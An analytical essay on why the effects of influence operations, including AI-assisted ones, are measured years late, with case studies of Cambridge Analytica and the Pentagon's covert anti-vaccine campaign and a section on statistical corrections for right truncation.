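# Measuring AI influence operations whose effects come to light years later

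## What influence operations are and why their effects come to light late

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or decisions that conceals its source, sponsor or coordination. Governments, political consultants and commercial contractors all run such operations. The concealment separates them from advertising, lobbying and ordinary argument, but it can be partial. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* includes partly covert efforts in its definition. The content does not have to be false. Facebook explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false, and that it would allow the same posts from people who were open about who they were.

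The visible part of an influence operation can look ordinary, as a case from October 2026 shows. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described a "Social Research Center" that presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, concluded that Russian operatives controlled the centre through an invented identity. The centre's local staff apparently did not know this and did their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work.

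Outsiders may take years to notice an operation like this. They usually take even longer to learn whether it changed anyone's mind, and they may never find out.

### One operation, stage by stage

In 2020, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation known for running fake social media accounts, operated a website called PeaceData. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) reconstructed it in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* as one of the test cases for their "kill chain", a list of ten steps that online operations tend to go through.

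In the planning stage, the operators opened encrypted email accounts and a PayPal account, set up web domains, and looked for job sites where they could find writers suited to their audience. To produce content, they invented editors with computer-generated faces, copied articles from genuine news sites, and paid freelancers who did not know whom they were working for. To distribute it, they posted links in Facebook groups with matching politics and asked the freelancers to share their pieces. They also recruited an unwitting contributor in the United States to run political adverts. The audience was everyone who saw this material in those groups and networks. The outcome would be any resulting change in what those people believed or did.

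Nimmo and Hutchins's kill chain has no step for an operation's outcome. They limited it to behaviour that investigators can observe or show with high confidence, and they use "engagement" to mean any attempt to interact with outsiders, whether or not it succeeds.

AI can now do part of the work at most of these stages, starting with profiling. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University analysed leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In a *Scaling Laws* podcast discussion (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), they described a system that gathers millions of data points a day from social media and builds psychological profiles of its targets.

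Writing is the most familiar use of AI in influence operations. Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher who took part in the same discussion, recalled that the Internet Research Agency's staff got American slang wrong when they posed as Americans, and plagiarised real posts to hide this. Both habits helped investigators find them. A language model makes neither mistake, and it can keep many personas going at once. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operator who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, among them students, mothers, clerks and investors.

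The newest element is conversation, since a model can answer when a target replies. Goldstein described an experiment in which his team fed people's LinkedIn profiles to a language model, sent each person a tailored email about presenting a paper somewhere far away, and followed up with a phone call in an AI-generated voice. He estimated that the technical work took about five minutes. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the targets clicked through, although clicking on a flattering invitation is very different from changing a political opinion.

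Uplift is how much more an operator can do with AI than without it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for uplift in an operation's speed, scale and depth, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

### Output, reach and effect

Output is what an operation produces. Reach is how many real people saw it. Effect is the difference between what people believed or did and what they would have believed or done without the operation.

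OpenAI (2025) gave unusually full figures for an operation that used an AI newsreader. The operation's output on its YouTube channel was 50 videos, which had about 255,000 views in total. Its reach was probably well below 255,000 people, since one person can watch several videos. The figures don't measure effect, though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. An operation can also produce a lot of content and reach almost no one. In another operation, OpenAI found many comments across several platforms, but often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI grades such cases on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far their content spread.

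Operators have an interest in blurring these distinctions. *On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020) gives the example of Andrés Sepúlveda, a Colombian operative who claimed to have worked on presidential elections in nine countries and judged success by how fast his rumours spread. Former staff of the data firm Cambridge Analytica likewise insisted that they had swayed votes, without offering measurements. Social media companies can also mislead when they publish reach or engagement figures as though they measured influence, because "evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect" (Wanless, 2020).

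Measuring an operation's effect is difficult in principle as well as in practice. If Y₁ is a person's support for some policy when the operation runs and Y₀ is their support when it does not, the effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can ever observe both, so researchers have to estimate the missing value, called the counterfactual, from similar people or places that the operation did not reach.

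In Taiwan's 2024 election, Chinese operations pushed a narrative against the Democratic Progressive Party, but the party won. As Benson pointed out, it might have won by more if nobody had targeted it, so its victory doesn't show that the operations failed.

### Four dates and three delays

Four dates matter in an operation's history: its start, its first detection by someone outside it, the first publication about it, and the first credible estimate of its effect. The detection delay runs from start to detection, the disclosure delay from detection to publication, and the evaluation delay from publication to the estimate.

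In an invented case, a region with 400,000 voters will decide in a referendum on 12 November 2023 whether to lease its port to a foreign company. A rival company secretly hires a contractor to turn people against the lease.

| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2023 | Start: the contractor begins building personas with a chatbot | |
| 4 February 2024 | First detection: an investigator at the AI company notices accounts writing comments as dockers and pensioners | Detection delay: 11 months |
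| 4 October 2024 | Publication: the AI company describes the case | Disclosure delay: 8 months |
| 4 June 2026 | First credible estimate: a university team reports on the effect | Evaluation delay: 20 months |

The total is 39 months. Voters rejected the lease in the ninth month, by a margin of 9,000 votes, so even publishing the findings on the day of detection would have been too late for them. Only earlier detection could have helped them. Faster publication would still have mattered to the next region with a port to lease.

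The estimate might go like this. The contractor's accounts posted 40,000 comments, and the platform's records show that 25,000 real people saw at least one. The university happened to have interviewed 4,000 voters in February 2023, and it interviewed them again after the vote. Among the roughly 250 who had seen the comments, support for the lease fell six points, from 52 to 46 per cent. Among everyone else it fell five points, from 52 to 47. A five-point drop would presumably have happened without the comments, so their estimated effect is a drop of one point.

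With 250 exposed people, the margin of error is around four points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a five-point drop to a three-point rise. The comparison also assumes that both groups would have shifted by the same amount without the operation, which is wrong if the contractor picked people who were already wavering. If that assumption holds, the operation did not decide the referendum, because even a five-point drop among 25,000 people is 1,250 switched votes, which changes the margin by 2,500.

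All four dates are seldom available for real cases. Anthropic's report, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report came out more than eight months after the earliest disruptions and within weeks of the latest. The disclosure delay is longer if Anthropic noticed an operation some time before stopping it.

### Where the time goes

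Operators deliberately cause much of the delay in detection. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated the websites of European news outlets, let only people in the target countries open its fake pages. Russian military intelligence deleted logs and files after hacking Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016. Sometimes the operators hardly needed to hide. DiResta recalled that the Internet Research Agency worked uninterrupted for almost three years from 2015 because no platform had a team looking for it until late 2017.

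The evidence of an influence operation is split among several parties. An AI company has the prompts and the drafts. A social media platform has the accounts, the technical traces behind them and the record of who saw what. The operator knows the client and the goal. Nimmo and Hutchins add that outside researchers often have the best view of behaviour across many platforms, and that no single team sees everything.

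Attribution, which means establishing who ran or paid for an operation, can lag well behind detection. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reported that Russian operatives had used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses, and that this revealed more about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

Researchers and platforms used to combine their findings routinely. DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that compared findings with the platforms and worked with them to decide who was behind a campaign. Critics called this cooperation collusion, and it ended. The observatory has since closed. DiResta says that data access Twitter once gave away now costs $40,000 a month. Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that the US government was also cutting back its work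 on exposing influence campaigns.

Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to stay silent. Privacy rules limit what they may share with each other, and even more what they may make public. Nimmo and Hutchins expected anything shared between institutions to be less detailed than what investigators use internally. A company that publishes a case also reveals that its product was useful to a propagandist. Contractors have clients to protect. GoLaxy's website had a fair amount of information about its work when Goldstein and Benson first looked, but less later.

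For these reasons, the fullest accounts tend to come from insiders who leak information or from prosecutors. A disgruntled employee leaked the GoLaxy documents, which go back several years. The US Justice Department's indictment of the Russian hackers of 2016 and its report on Russian interference exposed server leases, payments and emails that would normally have stayed private. The timing of such disclosures depends on a grievance or a criminal case and has little to do with when voters or researchers could use the information.

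The last obstacle is that any effect is hard to evaluate, because it is likely to be small compared with how much opinion ordinarily shifts, and operators often pick arguments that people already find persuasive. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher household electricity prices. Americans were already arguing about AI policy. If opposition to data centres grows, evaluators will have to work out how much of the growth is due to the comments and how much to electricity bills.

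Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. Suppose support for a policy is near 50 per cent and an operation moves it by one point among the people it reaches. A one-off survey would need about 39,000 respondents who had seen the material, and as many who had not, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The contractor in the port case reached only 25,000 people in all, too few for such a survey.

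### How few studies have measured impact

Researchers have written far more about what generative AI might do to public debate than about what it has done. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, January 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the technology's harms to the information environment. Just over a third raised the fear that it would undermine democratic decisions, and nine claimed to measure its impact.

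Those nine used surveys or experiments. Some asked people to tell AI-made content from human-made content, or asked how confident they were that they could. Others tested whether exposure to AI-made content affected memory. All were one-off laboratory studies on a narrow range of topics and media. None measured a change in political beliefs or votes, so none measured the effect of an influence operation in the sense used here. A person can fail to recognise an AI-written comment and still not be influenced by it. Two further publications only proposed ways to measure impact across a society, such as tracking trust over time or studying the aftermath of a sudden change in policy.

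In October 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta 2026) treated it as settled that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but left open whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

Lai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to missing baselines. To find out what AI has added, researchers need to know what operations produced and achieved before it, and most of the record consists of separate case studies that nobody has put into a common form. Some of that work has begun. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) estimates from 80 incidents how often operators use and combine particular techniques. This provides a baseline for what operators do, but a baseline for what people believe is harder to get, because nobody can go back and interview voters as they were before an operation started. In the port case, the 20-month evaluation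 delay ended only because the university already had its interviews from February 2023. Without them, earlier publication would not have brought the same estimate any sooner.

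## Operations exposed years later: Cambridge Analytica and the Pentagon's vaccine campaign

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of Americans, nearly all without their consent, to help election campaigns target adverts. The Pentagon's vaccine campaign was a covert US military effort in 2020 and 2021 to turn people in the Philippines, Central Asia and the Middle East against Chinese COVID-19 vaccines.

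The Pentagon's campaign fits the definition of an influence operation because soldiers and contractors posed as local people. Cambridge Analytica fits it only partly, because its clients included candidates who campaigned openly and the firm mainly hid the source of its data. Both cases predate chatbots, although Cambridge Analytica used machine learning to make its predictions. In both cases, Facebook employees knew a good deal that the public didn't know.

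### From a personality quiz to a voter file

The New York Times' *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018) traces Cambridge Analytica to SCL Group, a political and defence contractor in London. Alexander Nix, who ran SCL's small elections division, recruited Christopher Wylie in 2013. Wylie was a 24-year-old political operative who wanted to use psychological traits to influence voters. Robert Mercer, a wealthy Republican donor, helped pay for a $1.5 million pilot in that year's Virginia governor's race. The Republican candidate lost, but Mercer still invested $15 million afterwards. The new company lacked suitable data, because voting records and shopping histories help predict someone's politics but don't show whether the person is neurotic or agreeable.

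Researchers at Cambridge University's Psychometrics Centre had found a way to estimate personality from the public Facebook pages that people "like". The centre declined to work with Cambridge Analytica, but Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university, agreed to.

Two complaints that US regulators filed in July 2019 describe what he did almost month by month. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed one against Cambridge Analytica (*In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, 2019), and the Securities and Exchange Commission filed the other against Facebook (SEC, 2019). Both consist of allegations. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. Nix and Kogan also settled, while Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never responded, according to *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*.

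Kogan's main asset was an app he had created in November 2013, when Facebook still let apps collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. In April 2014 Facebook closed this route to new apps but gave existing ones another year, so Cambridge Analytica could not have got the same access by building its own app. In May Kogan asked Facebook to extend his access beyond the deadline. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms, but it left the app running until then.

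On 4 June 2014, Kogan's new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract with SCL to collect Facebook data in 11 US states, give each person a personality score and match the scores to voter records.

That summer, a survey company recruited about 270,000 American Facebook users and paid them a few dollars each to take the quiz and give the app access to their profiles. Half of the participants initially refused access. Kogan and the firm then added a promise that the app would not download names "or any other identifiable information", but it collected each user's Facebook ID, which links to a named profile. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid the costs, which the FTC puts at over $500,000 and The New York Times at over $800,000.

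The app took the names, birth dates, locations and likes of participants' friends. The FTC estimates that it took data from 50 to 65 million friends, or roughly 200 for every person who took the quiz. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people worldwide were affected in all.

Kogan then had to score the quiz-takers' friends, who had not taken the quiz themselves. He had both survey answers and likes for the quiz-takers, so an algorithm could learn which likes went with which answers. It could then predict a friend's personality from likes alone. The scores followed the OCEAN model, which rates people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the original Cambridge research, for instance, liking the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop could point to a conservative and conventional personality. Kogan generally wanted at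 least ten likes before he trusted a score.

A campaign can use a score only if it knows which voter the score describes, so Kogan and the firm matched the Facebook profiles to SCL's voter database by name, birth date and location. The combined record could hold a person's voter ID, address, age, likely party, voting frequency and predicted personality. The first deliveries, in autumn 2014, covered about 2.1 million voters. A second contract in January 2015 added the other 39 states, and by the end of May Kogan had handed over data on about 30 million people. Most of the data arrived after the 2014 midterm elections, the first American elections the company worked on.

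The last stage was advertising. SCL calculated further scores, such as partisanship, and grouped similar people into clusters that a campaign could target. AggregateIQ, a Canadian company, placed online adverts for SCL's clients in October 2014. *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015) reports that, according to election filings checked that December, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign had paid Cambridge Analytica $750,000 in 2015. In the autumn of 2016, Facebook's advertising staff could see that the firm was naming some clients' target audiences after personality traits.

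It is much less clear how much of this served Donald Trump's campaign, which the firm joined in 2016. Nix said the profiles had helped shape Trump's strategy, but campaign officials disputed this. Nix also said there had been too little time to model Trump's voters fully, and that the work had drawn on "legacy psychographics" from the Cruz campaign.

### Two disclosures, 27 months apart

Some Facebook employees distrusted Cambridge Analytica before any newspaper wrote about its data. In a September 2015 email, which Facebook released with others in 2019, one of them called it a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company", according to CBS News' *Facebook Staff Had Concerns About 'Sketchy' Cambridge Analytica Year Before 2016 Election*. The employees suspected the firm of scraping (automatically copying data from public pages). Facebook maintains that this was separate from Kogan's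 app, and the emails appear to support that. But Kogan testified that he and his business partner had each discussed their activities with Facebook, and that nobody there had seemed worried.

The Guardian broke the story on 11 December 2015, reporting that Kogan had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and that the Cruz campaign was using the resulting profiles. Leswing summarised the article the same day and noted that most of those users had never given permission. Both articles described the quiz, the collection of friends' data and the lack of consent eleven months before the 2016 presidential election.

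Facebook handled what followed in private. Within days, Kogan and Cambridge Analytica both confirmed to Facebook that he had passed on personality scores. In June 2016 he disclosed that he had also handed over the underlying data. Cambridge Analytica did not certify that it had deleted everything until April 2017. More than 30 Facebook employees learned of the breach, according to the SEC, yet the company kept describing data misuse to investors as a hypothetical risk. When reporters asked in 2017, Facebook said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. It later paid $100 million to settle the case, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019).

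On 17 March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer published the account that made Cambridge Analytica notorious. Facebook had acknowledged the breach the day before, after a week of questions from reporters. Much of the outline had been public for more than two years, but the new account had stronger evidence. Wylie spoke under his own name, other former employees and contractors backed up parts of the story, and the reporters had emails and financial records. They had also seen some of the raw data, so the deletion certificates could not all be true. The firm filed for bankruptcy that May.

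The Cambridge Analytica dates are hard to fit into a scheme with a single "first publication" date. The story was public in December 2015, but Facebook didn't admit it until an insider with documents forced it to. An earlier first article would have helped little if it had met the same response.

### What the Information Commissioner found

In 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, began investigating the political use of personal data. It gave its final account in a letter from the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to a committee of MPs. Parliament published the letter on 6 October 2020 as *Letter from Elizabeth Denham CBE, Information Commissioner, re ICO investigation*.

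The inquiry had material that no journalist or academic could have obtained. ICO (2020) lists 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, plus paper files and cloud storage. Investigators tried to reconstruct how the firm had gathered, combined and used its data by comparing datasets and code samples with contracts, invoices, emails and witness statements. They mainly wanted to learn whether somebody could do it again and what the risks would be. Several devices were encrypted or damaged, the firm had kept poor records, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

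SCL built its models mostly with free, widely available software libraries, trying different combinations of standard methods until it found the most accurate one for a given dataset. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. The models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had helped to train them. The ICO thought their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower", but gave no figure. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 30 million people Kogan scored had taken the quiz, so this doubt applied to nearly all of his scores.

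SCL's marketing promised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO suspected was an exaggeration. The ICO's incomplete list of the firm's data in September 2015 also suggests exaggeration. A person who appeared in every file with a stated number of data points per individual would have had about 4,100, and the largest of those files covered 160 million people. Internal messages showed that staff also had doubts about the models and their bosses' public statements.

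The letter says that campaigns in American elections used at least some of Kogan's data, but it describes use in the 2016 presidential race only as a suspicion. The investigators could not determine whether any particular campaign had used any particular part of the data.

The ICO's conclusions about the Brexit referendum were firmer. Kogan had sold Cambridge Analytica data about registered American voters, so in the ICO's view the Leave campaigns could not have used it. The firm did appear to have done a little work for Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group, on membership data from the UK Independence Party. SCL and Kogan's company also appeared to have considered targeting British voters in 2014, but the ICO found that they had not gone ahead.

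### Replies to the letter

Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP who had sat on the committee's predecessor, replied in the week the letter appeared. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, Lucas (2020) complained that the ICO had promised a full report in April 2019 but sent a letter of limited scope.

Lucas's most specific objection was about AggregateIQ, which had worked for SCL in America and for four pro-Brexit campaigns in Britain. Facebook had at first told the ICO that two of those campaigns, Vote Leave and BeLeave, had used three of the same target audiences. AggregateIQ said that a junior employee had made a mistake, which was corrected the next day, and that its rules prohibited sharing data between campaigns. The ICO accepted both statements. Lucas thought this was too trusting. He pointed out that Canada's privacy regulator had been much harsher,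 finding that AggregateIQ lacked adequate consent to pass Vote Leave's personal data to Facebook.

MPs raised similar points with Denham in January 2021. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021), Kevin Brennan said that the Canadian regulator had also found AggregateIQ illegally using SCL's datasets. He added that Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive, had since published evidence of a closer partnership between the two companies. Denham replied that the letter completed a series of three earlier reports, and that the ICO had found no close relationship between the companies at the time of the referendum. She offered to explain that finding in a private briefing, which would do little to help anyone else check it.

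These objections weaken the letter's conclusion about whether the Leave campaigns shared data with one another, because it relies partly on AggregateIQ's word. The finding about Kogan's data does not rely on the company's word, since records matched to American voters don't help anyone find British ones. Lucas did not dispute this finding, and wrote that informed people had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. But he read the letter as confirming that the Facebook data had helped Trump's 2016 campaign, which the letter describes only as a suspicion.

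The hearing also showed how one inquiry can put evidence out of reach of another. The US Senate Intelligence Committee had reported in August 2020 that it could not obtain Cambridge Analytica's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. Denham told the MPs that the senators had never asked her office for them, and that she would have shared them if they had made a proper request.

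### The missing estimate of votes

The ICO investigated whether organisations had handled personal data lawfully, and its evidence came from those who sold the targeting. It did not compare voters who saw the adverts with similar voters who did not, so this evidence does not show whether anyone voted differently because of them.

Even if the models' personality scores were close to random, so that tailoring adverts to them added almost nothing, the adverts themselves may still have persuaded people. Measuring both effects requires comparing tailored adverts with untailored ones, and adverts with no adverts. Experiments on personalised political messages can make the first comparison in general, but they can't show what this firm's adverts did in 2016.

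Election results can't substitute for a measurement of the firm's effect. The Republican in the Virginia pilot lost, Cruz lost the nomination and Trump won the presidency, all with some form of help from the same firm.

### Voters marked "Deterrence"

On 28 September 2020, days before the ICO's letter, Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign that held details of almost 200 million Americans. *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting* (Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues) found that an algorithm had sorted millions of voters in 16 contested states into eight groups, one of them labelled "Deterrence". Trump's chief data scientist later publicly described this group as people the campaign hoped would not vote.

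The group included 3.5 million Black Americans, far more than their share of the population would suggest.

| State | Black share of population | Black share of "Deterrence" group |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 32% | 61% |
| North Carolina | 22% | 46% |
| Wisconsin | 5.4% | 17% |

A follow-up, Channel 4 News' *Trump's 2016 campaign wanted 40% of Black voters in Florida not to* (2020), reported that 40 per cent of Florida's Black voters, almost 700,000 people, had the label.

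These figures are good evidence of how the campaign classified people, but they don't show that the algorithm used race. Black Americans vote heavily for the Democrats, so a model built to identify likely Clinton supporters would pick out many of them even without data on race.

There is less evidence of what the campaign did with the label. A confidential Cambridge Analytica document recorded $55,000 of spending in Georgia on a video that showed Hillary Clinton using the phrase "super predators" about Black youths and was aimed at African Americans. That contradicts the campaign's 2016 digital director, who had said he was almost certain it had run no adverts targeting African Americans. The document doesn't prove that the people in the "Deterrence" group received the video. Many of the campaign's Facebook adverts disappeared once the campaign stopped paying for them, and Facebook kept no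 public archive of adverts at the time. Rabkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can establish how the group was targeted unless Facebook or the campaign releases its records.

The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020) reported that Trump's re-election team called the story "fake news", and that an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material.

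Channel 4 also noted that Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years. The fall may have had other causes, most obviously Barack Obama's absence from the ballot. A better test may be possible because American voter files record who voted. If the leaked files include the algorithm's underlying scores, a researcher could compare turnout among people who only just fell into the "Deterrence" group and people who only just missed it. The two groups should be similar in other respects, so a difference in turnout would be an estimate of the effect of the label and any adverts that followed from it.

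### The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines

In the spring of 2020, Chinese officials were suggesting without evidence that an American had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. China was also sending medical supplies to poorer countries and promising them vaccines. American commanders in the Pacific wanted to retaliate. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes the campaign that followed. An officer involved told the reporters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

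Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that posed as Filipinos. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and they centered on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". Their posts attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which would become the first available in the Philippines. A parallel effort in Central Asia and the Middle East played on fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law therefore forbade them. X's investigators traced more than 150 accounts to the US military's Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. The military also used Facebook and Instagram. Its fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts.

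Many people knew about the campaign while it was running. At least six senior State Department officials objected but could not stop it, because a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass diplomats when running such operations against China or Russia. Facebook's staff easily spotted the fake accounts, and in the summer of 2020 its executives warned the Pentagon about them. The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It also promised to stop the COVID-19 propaganda, but the propaganda continued.

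Facebook then took the matter to the Biden administration shortly after the January 2021 inauguration. The National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging that spring. Reuters found anti-vaccine posts from as late as April and other deceptive COVID-19 posts from that summer.

An exposé can correctly identify an influence network without revealing the most harmful thing it did. In 2022, a Stanford University report flagged some of the same accounts as pro-Western bots, and a newspaper revealed that the Pentagon was reviewing its secret propaganda. Neither disclosed that the military had been discouraging vaccination.

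The secrecy lasted mainly because the people who knew had reasons to keep quiet. Only a small circle in the military and intelligence agencies knew about such programmes officially, and exposure could have damaged alliances. Facebook complained in private meetings. Technical concealment mattered much less. The Pentagon's own audit found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had been sloppy in hiding where the accounts came from.

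Reuters uncovered the Pentagon's vaccine campaign by interviewing more than two dozen current and former officials, contractors and researchers. Former military officials described the Philippine accounts, and the reporters then found matching accounts on X. X removed the accounts after Reuters asked about them, which stopped the deception but made the posts harder for outside researchers to study.

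Reuters could not determine whether the campaign had caused deaths by discouraging vaccination. Esperanza Cabral, a former Philippine health secretary, said she was sure that many people who died of COVID-19 did not need to die. Her judgement about the epidemic doesn't separate the campaign's effect from other causes. Within a week of the article, some Philippine lawmakers called for an inquiry into the harm.

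The low vaccination rate in the Philippines in mid-2021 may have had causes other than the Pentagon's campaign. In June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But vaccines had been available there only since March, and Filipinos had other reasons to hesitate, including a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 and distrust of China over the South China Sea.

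A real effect could just as easily fail to show up in national figures. If, for illustration, 50,000 Filipinos saw the posts and one in twenty refused a vaccine because of them, that would be 2,500 people. Some of them might have died as a result, but the effect would not be visible in statistics for a country of 114 million. An audience a hundred times larger would mean 250,000 refusals, still only about 0.2 per cent of the population. As in the port case, a researcher would need the platforms' records of who saw the posts and a baseline from before the campaign.

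### Dates and delays

The delays arose at different stages in the two cases. Facebook noticed the Pentagon's accounts within months, so better detection could have removed very little of the four-year delay before the public heard about the vaccine campaign. If Facebook had published its findings in the summer of 2020, it could have avoided nearly all of that delay and exposed the campaign before any Filipino was offered Sinovac. Earlier detection could have exposed Cambridge Analytica up to 18 months sooner, but a further 27 months passed between the first article and the one that Facebook could not dismiss.

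The table dates the start of Cambridge Analytica's operation to its contract with Kogan's company. It lists State Department diplomats as insiders because they worked for the government that ran the Pentagon's campaign.

| | Cambridge Analytica | Pentagon vaccine campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 June 2014 | Spring 2020 |
| First detection by an outsider | By 11 December 2015, by The Guardian | Summer 2020, by Facebook |
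| First publication | 11 December 2015; fuller account on 17 March 2018 | 14 June 2024; some accounts exposed in 2022, without the vaccine campaign |
| Detection delay | At most 18 months | A few months |
| Disclosure delay | Very short for the first article; about 27 months for the fuller account | Almost four years |
| Estimate of effect | None in the ICO letter of October 2020 | None in the Reuters investigation |
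| Evaluation delay | Still running when Parliament published the letter, almost 58 months after the first article | Still running when the investigation appeared |
| What broke the secrecy | The Guardian's article, then Wylie's testimony and internal documents | Former officials who talked to Reuters |

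## Why the known cases understate the delay

Cambridge Analytica's work and the Pentagon's vaccine campaign both took a long time to become public, but they did become public. Operations that are still secret are missing from any list of known cases, and they include the ones with the longest delays. The average delay among known cases is therefore shorter than the true average. The error is largest for recent operations, because only those exposed quickly can be known yet.

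Statisticians call this right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, a review of methods, explains it with COVID-19 deaths up to 5 April 2020. Among people who fell ill on 31 March, only those who died in under five days could be in the data. The disease would therefore seem to kill recent patients faster, even if it had not changed.

An influence operation joins a list of known cases only when somebody reports it publicly, so truncation depends on the detection and disclosure delays combined. A list compiled at the end of 2023 would have omitted the Pentagon's vaccine campaign, even though Facebook had known about the accounts since the summer of 2020.

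The evaluation delay is easier to handle. Once a case is public, anyone can see that its effect has not yet been estimated and record the delay as "58 months so far". Such records are called censored, and standard methods can use them. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that dropping them leads analysts to underestimate the delay, as truncation does.

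### An illustration with 100 operations

Suppose ten operations start every January from 2017 to 2026. In each group of ten, five surface after exactly one year and the other five after exactly six years, so the true average delay is 3.5 years.

By the end of 2026, 65 of the 100 operations are public, 45 with a one-year delay and 20 with a six-year delay. Their average delay is (45 × 1 + 20 × 6) / 65, or about 2.5 years.

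| Start years | Operations started | Public by the end of 2026 | Average delay of the public ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 40 | 40 | 3.5 years |
| 2021–2025 | 50 | 25 | 1 year |
| 2026 | 10 | 0 | – |

An analyst who saw only the public cases would wrongly conclude that operations became half as common in 2021 and that investigators began exposing them more than three times as fast.

### How epidemiologists correct for late reports

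Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, when many recent infections haven't been reported yet. They correct for this by comparing each case's delay only with delays short enough to have been observed by the time of the analysis.

Let a be an operation's age when the list is compiled, f(d) the share of all operations that surface after exactly d years, and F(a) the share that surface within a years. An operation of age a can be on the list only if its delay is no longer than a. The probability that a listed operation of that age had delay d is therefore

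f(d) / F(a)

The analyst multiplies these probabilities across all the listed operations and looks for the f that makes the product largest.

In the illustration, only operations from 2017 to 2020 are old enough to have come to light after six years. Of the 40 of these on the list, 20 took six years to come to light, so f(6) is one half. The other 20 took one year, so the corrected average delay is 3.5 years.

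The same figures can be used to correct the count of operations, a method epidemiologists call nowcasting. The estimated number that started in a given year is the number listed for that year divided by F(a). For each year from 2021 to 2025, that is 5 / 0.5, or ten. The method can't produce an estimate for 2026, because no operation surfaces in under a year, so F(a) is zero.

*Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) applied this correction to 65 early COVID-19 cases, and the estimated average time from infection to symptoms rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The estimated time by which 99 per cent of people would have symptoms rose from 10 to 14 days.

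The corrected average can also be very unstable. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* examined 64 lymphomas that followed treatment with one class of drug. The uncorrected average delay was 135 weeks under two of the three curves fitted to the data. After correction, the three curves gave 193, 567 and 581 weeks, and the upper limit for one of them was 1.8 trillion weeks. Data from a limited period contain little information about delays longer than that period. If some influence operations take 20 years to surface, or never do, they will be missing from a ten-year list, and the corrected average will still be too short.

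The basic method also assumes that delays don't change over time, but for influence operations they almost certainly have. Platforms had no dedicated teams until late 2017, and the United States has since cut back. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign influence campaigns in April 2025, after the Pentagon had cancelled a research programme that funded work on them (Greene, 2025, *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research*). If exposure now takes longer, a correction based on older delays will be too small, and some of the missing cases will look like a real decline.

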